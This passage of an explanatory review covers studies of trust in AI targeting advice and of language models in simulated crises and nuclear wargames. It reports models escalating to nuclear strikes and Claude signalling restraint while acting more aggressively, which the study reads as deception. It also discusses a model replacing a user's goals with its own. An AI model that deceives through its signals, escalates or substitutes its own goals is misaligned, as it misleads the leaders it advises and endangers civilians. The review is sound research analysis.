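| Effect of the advice or its source | Fewer approvals on the system's information, until more detail was shown | None detected | 48% changed their choice |

Trust in the adviser does not explain these results on its own. Some American cadets doubted that a robot could understand morality, yet the robot's advice persuaded about the same share of cadets as the human's did. Whether people could assess the advice for themselves may explain the results better. A cadet can agree that fewer deaths are better without trusting whoever pointed it out, and a gunner who can see the rifle does not need the label. Israeli officers given only a claim about a target could not check it by reasoning or by sight, and the source of the advice made a difference to them.

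This fits all three studies, but they differ in so many ways that it remains a guess. The aircraft experiments provide some evidence against it, because hiding an aircraft's decisive features made people only slightly more likely to switch.

Whether a right answer exists matters more for judging the results. Dobos and colleagues could say whether each shot was correct, but if a cadet switched from sacrificing soldiers to sacrificing civilians, nobody can say whether the new decision was better or worse without first settling the moral question. Calibrated trust therefore has no clear meaning for such advice. Researchers can still look for faults that people on both sides would recognise, such as misreading the casualty figures or changing one's mind only because of the order of the arguments.

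### When nobody will die

The obvious objection to all three studies is that the participants knew nobody would die. The Australian researchers criticised earlier work for relying on surveys alone and filmed realistic threats instead, but their cadets still knew that the people they clicked on were actors.

There is some evidence that participants took the imaginary deaths seriously. The Israeli personnel responded to the level of expected civilian harm, and one American cadet refused to let only civilians die because it "would make me a monster". The fact that the scenarios weren't real also matters less for comparisons than for absolute approval rates. If it made everyone more willing to approve strikes, approvals would rise whether the information came from a human or a machine, and the gap between the two could stay the same.

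The gap might be different in war, though, because rejecting a target there has consequences that it doesn't have in a survey. An officer may have to justify the decision to a commander, and the fighters who survive may kill the officer's own soldiers. Survey respondents also know that researchers will read their answers, as a reader at Schneier's blog pointed out, and may want to look careful. The same reader quotes a passage in the paper about reports that many operators of Lavender approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The Israeli military denies that AI makes its decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. The reports and the experiments could both be accurate, since people who hesitate over a machine's recommendation in a survey may stop hesitating after hundreds of recommendations, with a superior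 waiting for the next approval.

Higher stakes could equally make people more cautious about machines, as the gap at high levels of collateral damage suggests. An exercise could show which pressure is stronger. Officers would work through a full shift of proposed targets, some with known faults, at wartime pace, and would have to account to a commander for delays and refusals. The exercise would also involve no deaths, but officers would experience real fatigue and pressure from an impatient superior.

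## How language models and human experts choose in simulated crises

In an international crisis, a government has to decide whether to threaten its rival, fight or give way. Nobody can judge such a choice right or wrong with much confidence, so researchers compare what language models choose in simulated crises with what experts, students or other models choose. In these studies the model plays a government or its advisers, and no person makes a final choice after seeing its answer. The results therefore show what advice a leader might get, but not whether the leader would follow it.

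### Experts and older models in a crisis over Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams and with teams simulated by three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models are several generations old, so their choices are now mostly of historical interest. The study is still useful because it used expert human players, which most newer studies lack.

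In the game, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advises the President. The President's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, the team recommends when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team picks responses from a list ranging from diplomacy to invasion. For each simulated game, one model read the same briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote out their discussion and gave their choices. Each setup ran 80 times.

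| | Actions chosen about as often as by experts (of 21) | Aggressive in the second move after an aggressive first move | Aggressive in the second move after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The oldest model matched the experts on the most actions, but a match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 48 expert teams and 80 simulated ones, they could have missed a gap of up to about 18 percentage points.

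Some differences between the models and the experts appeared in every version of the experiment. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. In the second move, all three favoured increasing weapons production at home. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire at the Chinese vessels. It did so more often when the briefing included the President's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have been responding to the first priority, protecting American lives.

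In the simulated discussions, players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly answered each other, even when they were instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". A staff that used such a discussion to test a plan would seem to get several opinions, but without the dissent that might expose groupthink.

Writing out the discussion also changed the choices, making GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive. This brought them closer to the experts, so without it they must have been milder than the experts. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussion got longer. Part of this increase may come from the measure, which subtracts the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. Longer discussions led the models to choose more actions, and a team that picks more actions of every kind can score as more aggressive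 without preferring force more strongly.

The researchers then described the players on a team as all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths. Neither description significantly changed any model's choices in either move. These models therefore could not show how a hawkish or dovish group would act, which is one of the main things people use wargames to find out.

In another study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight countries over 14 simulated days. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and a few runs led to sudden nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only model that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a model to give answers that people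 rate highly.

### A nuclear tournament between newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two sides moved at the same time, and each turn had three phases. A model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next action and gave its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Models received only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each a number, up to 1,000, for analysis.

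This record lets us compare what each model announced, expected and did. GPT-5.2 and Claude acted as they had signalled roughly three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude's signals were reliable at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception. Claude chose the signal and the action together, which supports his interpretation, but its written reasons do not prove what produced the choice.

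| | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The win and loss counts exclude games that models played against themselves, but the percentages include them. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and strategic ones for striking an enemy's homeland.

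The paper gives 95% (20 of the 21 games) both as the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons and as the share in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. Models reached general nuclear war far less often, three times in all. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. According to the main text, GPT-5.2 had chosen lower levels of nuclear action that the simulation then raised, but according to some footnotes it chose full war itself.

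Payne's simulation included random accidents to imitate the confusion of war. An accident always replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent never learned that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of games. The game's design therefore caused some of the recorded escalation, both directly and through opponents' reactions.

No model in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. This is harder to explain by accidents. The mildest action the models chose was a return to the starting position, in about 7% of moves. Threats also rarely made opponents back down. The other side de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

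#### The effect of deadlines

Twelve games had a fixed last turn, and GPT-5.2 escalated much further in those. Its median peak on the escalation ladder was 175, a level of nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of the others.

Claude's opponents did not adapt. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. A forecast based on past restraint fails when the opponent is about to run out of time, so an adviser that made this mistake could leave a leader overconfident.

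The reversal in GPT-5.2's results is unlikely to be luck alone. If its six wins against rivals had been spread at random among 12 games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. But Payne acknowledges that deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. Those with a deadline included fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival, which might call for stronger action anyway. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

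A last turn also changes what is sensible within the game. Two deadline games ended with a decisive nuclear strike on the final turn, and because play stopped there, the striking side never had to govern a ruined country. The willingness to take such a gamble may be due as much to the game's ending as to the model.

#### No human players

No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show that models are more likely than humans to use nuclear weapons. Payne notes that no state has used one in war since 1945, while his models routinely did. But real leaders face real deaths, and people also behave differently when they are playing a game. Lamparth's experts were aggressive in the second move 65% of the time even after a de-escalatory first move. Payne also says Lamparth's study found models significantly more aggressive than the experts, but its mixed results don't support so strong a claim.

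Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared newer models with people, though only graduate students. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, and groups of students faced the same four crises, such as a dispute between the United States and Europe over Greenland. The models picked the students' action 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but agreement fell to between 16% and 33% in the second.

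Each decision offered three to six options, so random picking would have matched the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance. This may not be a fault, since two groups of students might also have disagreed. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, which suggests that escalation in such exercises comes partly from how the crisis unfolds.

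### How much the choice of model matters

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, tested models with questionnaires instead of games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They swapped different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers.

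The models differed most on escalation and intervention. In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, when the choice was between using force and holding back, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45%. A ministry that switched AI suppliers could therefore get much more warlike advice without anyone deciding on a more warlike policy. Models also differed in how often they chose to attack civilian objects. In the 90 simulated conflicts in Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90.

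The seven models in the CSIS test also recommended force more readily for the United States and Britain than for Russia and China. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes this to the training data. That explanation may be right, but the test could not show it because developers do not publish that data. The benchmark also has no correct answers, so a difference between countries is not necessarily an error.

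A follow-up on nuclear policy found a different ranking of countries. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 151 scenarios, asked every version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea (31%) and least often when advising the United States (10%). The two results are compatible because the first test counted all kinds of force while the second counted only nuclear options, and a country with strong conventional forces has less need of nuclear threats.

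The new benchmark also measured how consistent the answers were. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but agreement would not show that the advice was good. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

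### Changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter argue that users can control escalation with simple changes. They reused Rivera's game, which has eight countries and lasts 14 days, and had one small model, Mistral-7B, play all of them. Each action carried a score from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran each setup ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
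|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Write private thoughts on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. Each change to the instructions added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear attacks fell to zero. However, the published average implies only about six such attacks across all ten original runs, so a few bad days could account for much of the drop. Under the best settings, scores still rose over the 14 days, but more slowly.

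Lowering a model's temperature makes its most likely answer even more likely, whether that answer is restraint or force. Suppose a model that answers with a single word chooses restraint 70% of the time and force 30%. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so restraint rises to about 84%. Force would rise by the same amount if it had started at 70%. Elbaum and Panter note that the models in the first CSIS benchmark differed widely even at a temperature of zero.

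The instruction to think about de-escalation probably has a more general effect, but it also steers the model toward restraint. An adviser who always recommends restraint would score very well on this scale, even when restraint makes an attack more likely. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game cannot measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. Their result shows that a user can make a model less escalatory, but not whether its advice improves.

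They also conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but results from one small model in one game are weak evidence for that conclusion. If 50 words of instructions can cut escalation by more than half, careless or aggressive instructions might increase it by as much, and the person reading the advice may never see them.

### One model, very different results

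GPT-5.2 appears in three of the 2026 studies of nuclear decisions, so their tests can be compared with the model held roughly constant. The third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), gave nine models the last move of a fictional contest. Each model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, and according to the prompt, that country's leaders expect it to win. A launch wins at once, and the other side cannot retaliate.

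| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, nuclear benchmark | One choice among five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Many turns against an opponent | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Many turns with a fixed end | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | One last move, where launching wins safely | 100% of answers |

Some of the spread in results comes from whether a study counts nuclear use per decision or per game. A model that used a nuclear weapon in 2% of its decisions would do so at least once in about a third of games lasting 20 turns, if each decision were independent. But this cannot explain the gap between the first row and the last, since both count single answers. The studies also used different settings, and Touchent limited how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering. Still, a model that nearly always launches nuclear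 weapons in one test and almost never in another has no fixed tendency to use them that a single test could measure.

All the models in these studies came out by early 2026, and Jensen and colleagues warn that their findings hold only for the versions they tested. Newer models may give different answers to the same questions, but judging them from one test will be just as hard.

### What could cause the escalation

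In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) argue that the cause of AI escalation is unknown. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players run a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after Red got new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear strikes.

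League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and drew no firm conclusion. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways that could each explain why their players showed more restraint. It did not at first assign goals, and it let players describe their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They also describe two rival explanations for the models' behavior. Payne attributes it to the models themselves, while the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to the texts that models learn from.

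#### Training texts

Panda and Reddie argue that writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and deterrence much more than de-escalation. A model that imitates this writing would have the same emphasis. Models may also repeat history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game.

Touchent's results are the best evidence that associations in the training texts can affect choices. In the scenario where Alpha, the nuclear-armed side, was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered, Touchent wrote the prompt in English and told the model to reason in English or Japanese. The launch rate was 93% with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. The prompts differed only in that instruction, so a faulty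 translation cannot explain the gap.

When the model reasoned in Japanese, it also used moral terms that were not in the prompt, such as the loss of life. Even in English, it launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral words, and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the experience of the bombings, leads the model to consider their human consequences. That is plausible, but five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so training texts cannot be the whole explanation.

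Training after pretraining also affects how models choose, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the texts they learned from. Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until a deadline made defeat certain. The record of GPT-4-Base, which lacked RLHF, in Rivera's study fits the idea that such training restrains models. However, outsiders cannot check what behavior any company rewarded, and models from different developers differ in many other ways.

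#### Prompts

In League and Dawson's game, the goal in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the weapons. Payne's prompts also assigned roles, describing one leader as unpredictable and telling a rising power that its chance might not come again. The models repeated these points when explaining why they escalated. Payne's paper presents one quotation as Gemini's strategy of seeming irrational, but according to the footnote, it comes from a game that Claude played against itself in the role of the unpredictable leader. Some of what looks like a model's personality may therefore come from the role it was assigned.

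Less obvious wording can also affect what models choose. Touchent's instruction to write all reasoning in English did not mention war, but the launch rate was 93% with it and 40% without it. In the nuclear benchmark, telling models that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The same wording had no significant effect on the other five models.

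#### The menu of actions

A list of options limits what a model can recommend and suggests what counts as normal. Two of the five escalation options in the nuclear benchmark were nuclear, so random answers would have been nuclear 40% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 8% to 23%, which is below chance. The same models would probably have chosen a nuclear option less often if it had been one of 20 options.

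Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions to see what their answer options had left out. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms-control answers proposed cooperating under conditions, which the original options, cooperate or refuse, did not allow. Two models had refused to cooperate about 70% of the time in the main test, and they may have refused in some of those cases only because they could not offer conditional cooperation.

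#### Scoring rules

A game's rules determine what counts as success. In Touchent's vignette, launching is always the winning move, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians. A model that launches is following its instructions, while one that refuses is adding a consideration that the game left out. Most people would prefer the one that refuses as an adviser on nuclear weapons, but a model that quietly replaces the user's goals with its own would be a worrying adviser on many other matters.

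The way researchers score results also affects how dangerous a model looks. The nuclear benchmark's main figure combines nuclear threats with actual use, and threats account for 22 points of GLM's 23%. On Elbaum and Panter's scale, one nuclear attack cancels out 30 of the most peaceful actions, so one rare event can change an average a great deal. That weighting may be reasonable, given how bad a nuclear attack would be, but it makes ten runs a very small sample.

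#### Separating the causes

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate two of these influences. It would hold the model version and the crisis fixed, and vary whether players set their own goals or are assigned them, and whether they choose moves from a list or describe them freely. A few hundred runs across the four combinations would be enough. If escalation appeared only with assigned goals, the earlier results would have reflected the design of the games more than the models. If it appeared in all four combinations, the model or its training would be the more likely cause.

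The experiment would need human experts for comparison, because a model that escalates in all four versions may only be doing what experts would do. Experts could play the same four versions and record a first choice, then see the model's recommendation and choose again. Comparing their two choices would also show whether a model's tendency to escalate changes what people decide.

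## Whether later human revisions show that the AI was right first

Suppose a human team and a language model play the same crisis game separately. The humans begin with threats and the model with diplomacy, but two turns later the humans choose diplomacy too. Their later choice does not by itself show that the model was right first, or that its advice would have spared them an error.

If humans later revise their choice to match the AI's earlier one, that does not establish that the AI was right first. The humans' later choice may be no better than their first. Even if it is better, it might have been a poor choice two turns earlier, and the humans might have rejected it then.

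Teams that change course on their own need the advice least. If 100 teams start with threats and 40 later turn to diplomacy, advice could have saved those 40 some time, but it could have changed the final choice only for the other 60. The 40 teams' revisions don't show whether the other 60 would have followed the advice.

### The Taiwan wargame

In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game that allows this kind of comparison. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two American committees, each with nine deputy-level officials, that advised the President on a confrontation with China. People played one committee, and GPT-4 played every official on the other. In the scenario, an American destroyer had broken down near the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese vessels had surrounded it. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee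 separately over three turns.

At first, the human committee authorised the Navy to use lethal force if necessary to reach the destroyer, and warned China that all options were open. The AI committee told the Navy to use force only if directly threatened, and proposed high-level talks. The models that Lamparth and colleagues tested also tended to hold fire more than experts did.

The committees worked independently, so the humans had no AI advice to accept or reject while they played. Jaffer and Jones only propose an AI "copilot" for a future game. The humans' later choices did not come much closer to the AI's.

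| Decision | Humans earlier | AI earlier | Humans later | Closer to the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | None | Limited, on Chinese commanders and some trade | Commanders, political leaders, President Xi and whole sectors | Partly |
| Blocked shipping | Threat to escort ships | Diplomatic pressure | Escorts, if China keeps blocking the strait | No |
| Message to China | All options are open | Seek a peaceful solution | An attack on an American satellite is an act of war | No |
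| Safety of US personnel | High priority | Top priority | Much lower priority | No |

Once the destroyer was moving again, the humans put access to the strait and a peaceful resolution ahead of protecting American personnel, which remained the AI's first priority throughout. They pursued a peaceful resolution with naval escorts and heavy sanctions, so their approach differed from the AI's even though the goal sounds similar.

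The finding that the AI's priorities stayed fixed also rests on little evidence. GPT-4 ranked the goals of only four of its nine officials in the first turn and none at the start of the second. In the third, the staff forgot to ask it for rankings.

The AI's recommendations, meanwhile, became firmer, as the humans' had been early on. When Chinese troops gathered near Kinmen and Matsu, two small Taiwanese-held island groups close to the mainland, the AI committee recommended preparing a rapid military response. The human committee judged the islands indefensible and did not authorise force to protect them. If moving to the other side's earlier position proves that the other side was right first, the AI's change would show that the humans were right to be firm from the start.

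The ending also gives the AI little support. China backed down against the humans, but against the AI it seized the islands and prepared to invade Taiwan. This is weak evidence too, because it comes from a single game in which Americans played China and had some contact with the human committee during its meetings. The China players also worked for the institute that Jaffer founded and directs, and Jaffer led the human committee before co-writing the report.

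The best evidence that advice would have helped comes from what the humans overlooked. The AI committee proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian preparations for Taiwan and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda. In debriefs, the human players said they would probably have considered, and often adopted, such ideas if staff or an AI copilot had suggested them. This is plausible because adding an evacuation plan is easier than reversing a decision to use force, though people are not always good at predicting what they would have done.

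### Other reasons for changing course

People may change course because the facts have changed. During the Taiwan game, the destroyer recovered, China cut off $145 billion of electronics exports to the United States, and a laser disabled an American satellite. The humans sanctioned Chinese commanders after that embargo, as part of a much larger economic response. This was the closest match with the AI's earlier advice, but they may have been right to wait. Whether a first choice was an error depends on what the committee knew at the time.

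An early choice can also make a later one possible. If threats persuade an opponent to negotiate, a team that moves from threats to talks may have been right both times. A model that recommended talks from the beginning would then have been wrong at first, even though the humans later agreed with it.

People revise their decisions when they think again, even without new facts or advice. In the Taiwan game, the officials were to give a preliminary recommendation at the start of each turn, and near the end they were asked whether the discussion had changed their views. Jaffer and Jones do not report the answers, which could have shown how much the human committee revised its choices through discussion alone.

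Some revisions will match the model's recommendation by chance, especially when there are few options. If the options are to do nothing, blockade or attack, a team that drops its first choice and picks another at random has a 50% chance of picking the one the model recommended.

Even when the menu of actions is long, human revisions can easily match the AI's advice by chance if teams can pick several actions. The Taiwan game listed about 20. Suppose the humans have not yet chosen 15 of them, and the AI has recommended four of those 15. If the humans add three at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one matches the AI's advice. The National Security Institute's press release (2023) reported that GPT-4's responses broadly mirrored many of the humans', which is therefore unsurprising. Broad labels produce more false matches. For example, both committees used diplomacy, but the humans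 used it mainly to set red lines and the AI to reduce tension.

People can also easily remember the revisions that matched the AI's advice and forget the rest. Imagine 90 games in which a team and a model disagree at first. The team later adopts the model's choice in 30 games, keeps its own in 30, and moves further from the model's in 30. An article about only the first 30 would make the model look far-sighted, even though teams moved away from its advice just as often as they adopted it. A model that always recommends restraint would also look far-sighted in every crisis that people eventually de-escalated.

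When revisions are counted fairly, a team's later match with the model's choice is still some evidence that the model was right first. Suppose teams later switch to a model's choice 40% of the time when it is better than their own and 20% of the time when it is worse. If the model's choice was equally likely to be better or worse beforehand, a match raises the chance that it was better from 50% to 67%. These rates are invented, and estimating the real ones would require an independent way to judge the choices.

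### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers changed course without advice from a machine. American intelligence had found Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The first meeting, on 16 October, ended with the Pentagon preparing to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* reports that almost all the advisers recommended air strikes. Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy.

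The shift from one option to the other was uneven. In the transcript *Thursday, October 18, 1962*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara leans towards a blockade because it reduces the risk of large-scale military action. He also complains that the group has not worked through how the Soviets would respond to each option. *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* lists a limited blockade as the President's tentative decision after that evening's meeting.

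The next morning, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy said that after a sleepless night he favoured an air strike. Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* shows that several others also argued for a strike, while Under Secretary of State George Ball wavered. *Friday, October 19, 1962* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had agreed that morning to recommend a massive strike without warning.

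The advisers then split into two groups, one to plan a blockade and the other a strike, and met again in the afternoon to criticise both plans. That morning, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had said that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike, but by the end of the day McNamara and other military representatives thought a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. Attorney General Robert Kennedy took particular note of this and firmly favoured a blockade as the first step.

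Whether a model seems to have been right first depends on which two moments someone compares. In the Cuban missile crisis, a model that recommended a blockade on 16 October would have seemed right first once Kennedy chose one. A model that recommended a strike on the evening of the 18th would also have seemed right first the next morning, when Bundy changed his mind and came to favor one.

New information and reconsideration probably both contributed to the change. By 18 October, the military had found more targets, which made a strike a larger operation than first thought. On 20 October, McNamara cited a new intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through a blockade, according to minutes at the JFK Library. The advisers had also spent hours arguing about consequences, and the records don't show how much of the change came from those arguments and how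 much from the new facts.

The early preference for a strike may have been a mistake, but the government did not act on it. Good advice on the first day might have saved several days of debate, though it would not have changed the final choice. In a crisis that lasted only hours, deciding sooner could matter much more.

The peaceful ending also does not prove that the blockade was the better choice, because nobody knows what a strike would have caused. Brookings argues that strikes could easily have led to Soviet escalation, perhaps by submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes. It also notes that the advisers did not know the extent of the Soviet nuclear arsenal already in Cuba. These facts strengthen the case for the blockade in hindsight, but they do not show that advisers who were unaware of them reasoned badly.

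### Models that already know the ending

A current language model that recommends a blockade for the Cuban missile crisis may be repeating what it learned in training. Its training data almost certainly include accounts of what Kennedy chose and how the crisis ended, and many of them praise his decision. The model's answer would then be weak evidence of how it would advise a leader in a new crisis.

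An AI adviser in 1962 could have learned only from what people had written by then. Brookings suggests that an AI trained on the doctrine of the time might have recommended destroying the missiles before they became operational. This is speculation, but it shows how much an AI's advice could depend on the date of its training data. No published study appears to have measured how much hindsight improves models' advice on historical crises.

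Removing names and dates from the question may not stop the model from recalling the historical answer. The Cuban missile crisis is still easy to recognise from a description of a superpower finding a rival's nuclear missiles on a nearby island. A better test would change a decisive fact, for example by adding reliable intelligence that the rival will sink any ship that enforces a blockade. If the model still recommended a blockade as readily as before, it would probably be recalling the historical answer.

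Researchers could also use crises that began after the model's training data ended. But there are few of these, and governments usually keep records of their discussions about them secret for years, so researchers would have little to compare the model's answers with.

The Taiwan game has the advantage of being fictional, so players cannot know how the crisis ends, but they can still draw on history. The human committee took its idea of escorting ships from the "Tanker War" of the 1980s, when the American navy protected shipping in the Persian Gulf. Applying the lessons of one crisis to another is a normal use of experience, for people and models alike, unlike answering a question about 1962 while knowing what happened next.

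### What senior officers say they would trust

Good early advice makes no difference if leaders ignore it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior American officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to study what makes them trust AI. Most were between 36 and 55 years old.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary many features of a description to estimate how much each one matters. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong opponent. Each officer read nine versions, which differed in nine features, such as the technology's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed. For each version, officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

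| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy | Shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |

On the original scale, the highest civilian casualties lowered trust by about 1.2 points and maximum precision raised it by about 0.4. Trust was almost the same under American and international regulation. Whether China, Russia or an ally had also adopted the technology made no clear difference. The ratings were fairly stable, since officers who saw the same description twice gave the same answer 87% of the time.

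The survey asked officers how much they trusted a system. They received no recommendation and made no initial choice, so they had nothing to revise. Their ratings also might not match their behavior in a crisis, when an officer might reject advice from a system they had rated 4 out of 5 or follow advice from one they had rated 2.

The descriptions also included how many civilians had died and how much the technology had contributed to the mission, so the officers knew the results before they rated the technology. A real commander has to decide whether to follow advice before knowing the result.

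Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe technology used by Army forces for tasks such as conducting strikes and relaying communications. He argues that the attitudes probably carry over between levels of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree add explicitly strategic scenarios. Those scenarios would be worth adding, because an officer could reasonably trust a precise drone and still distrust software that predicts how China will react to a blockade.

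### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study appears to have recorded experienced officials' choices in a strategic crisis before and after AI advice while also including a control group that reconsiders without advice. The closest military example is probably the cadets' wartime dilemma in *Robots in the moral loop*, which had no such control group.

Other crisis exercises addressed different questions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised games from 2023 in which researchers varied what experienced national security players knew about a rival's AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had experts discuss how an AI adviser might affect decisions in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In the National Security Institute's November 2025 game, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives rather than serving as a copilot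 (Wolfe, *Playing the Adversary*, 2026).

Some civilian experiments come closer in design. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play city managers who make a forecast, see advice from an AI or a human expert, and then submit a final forecast. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people stated how they would split a possible £97 prize with a charity, discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, and then made a binding decision. Neither kind of advice changed behaviour. The group without advice made only a final decision, so the experiment could not measure the effect of reconsidering.

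Advice may have more influence in other tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision and found that AI advice moved them away from their initial leanings on average. This also held for strategic tasks, which in economics are those where the result depends on what others choose. If the effect carried over to crises, AI advice might temper a team's first impulse, whether that impulse was good or bad.

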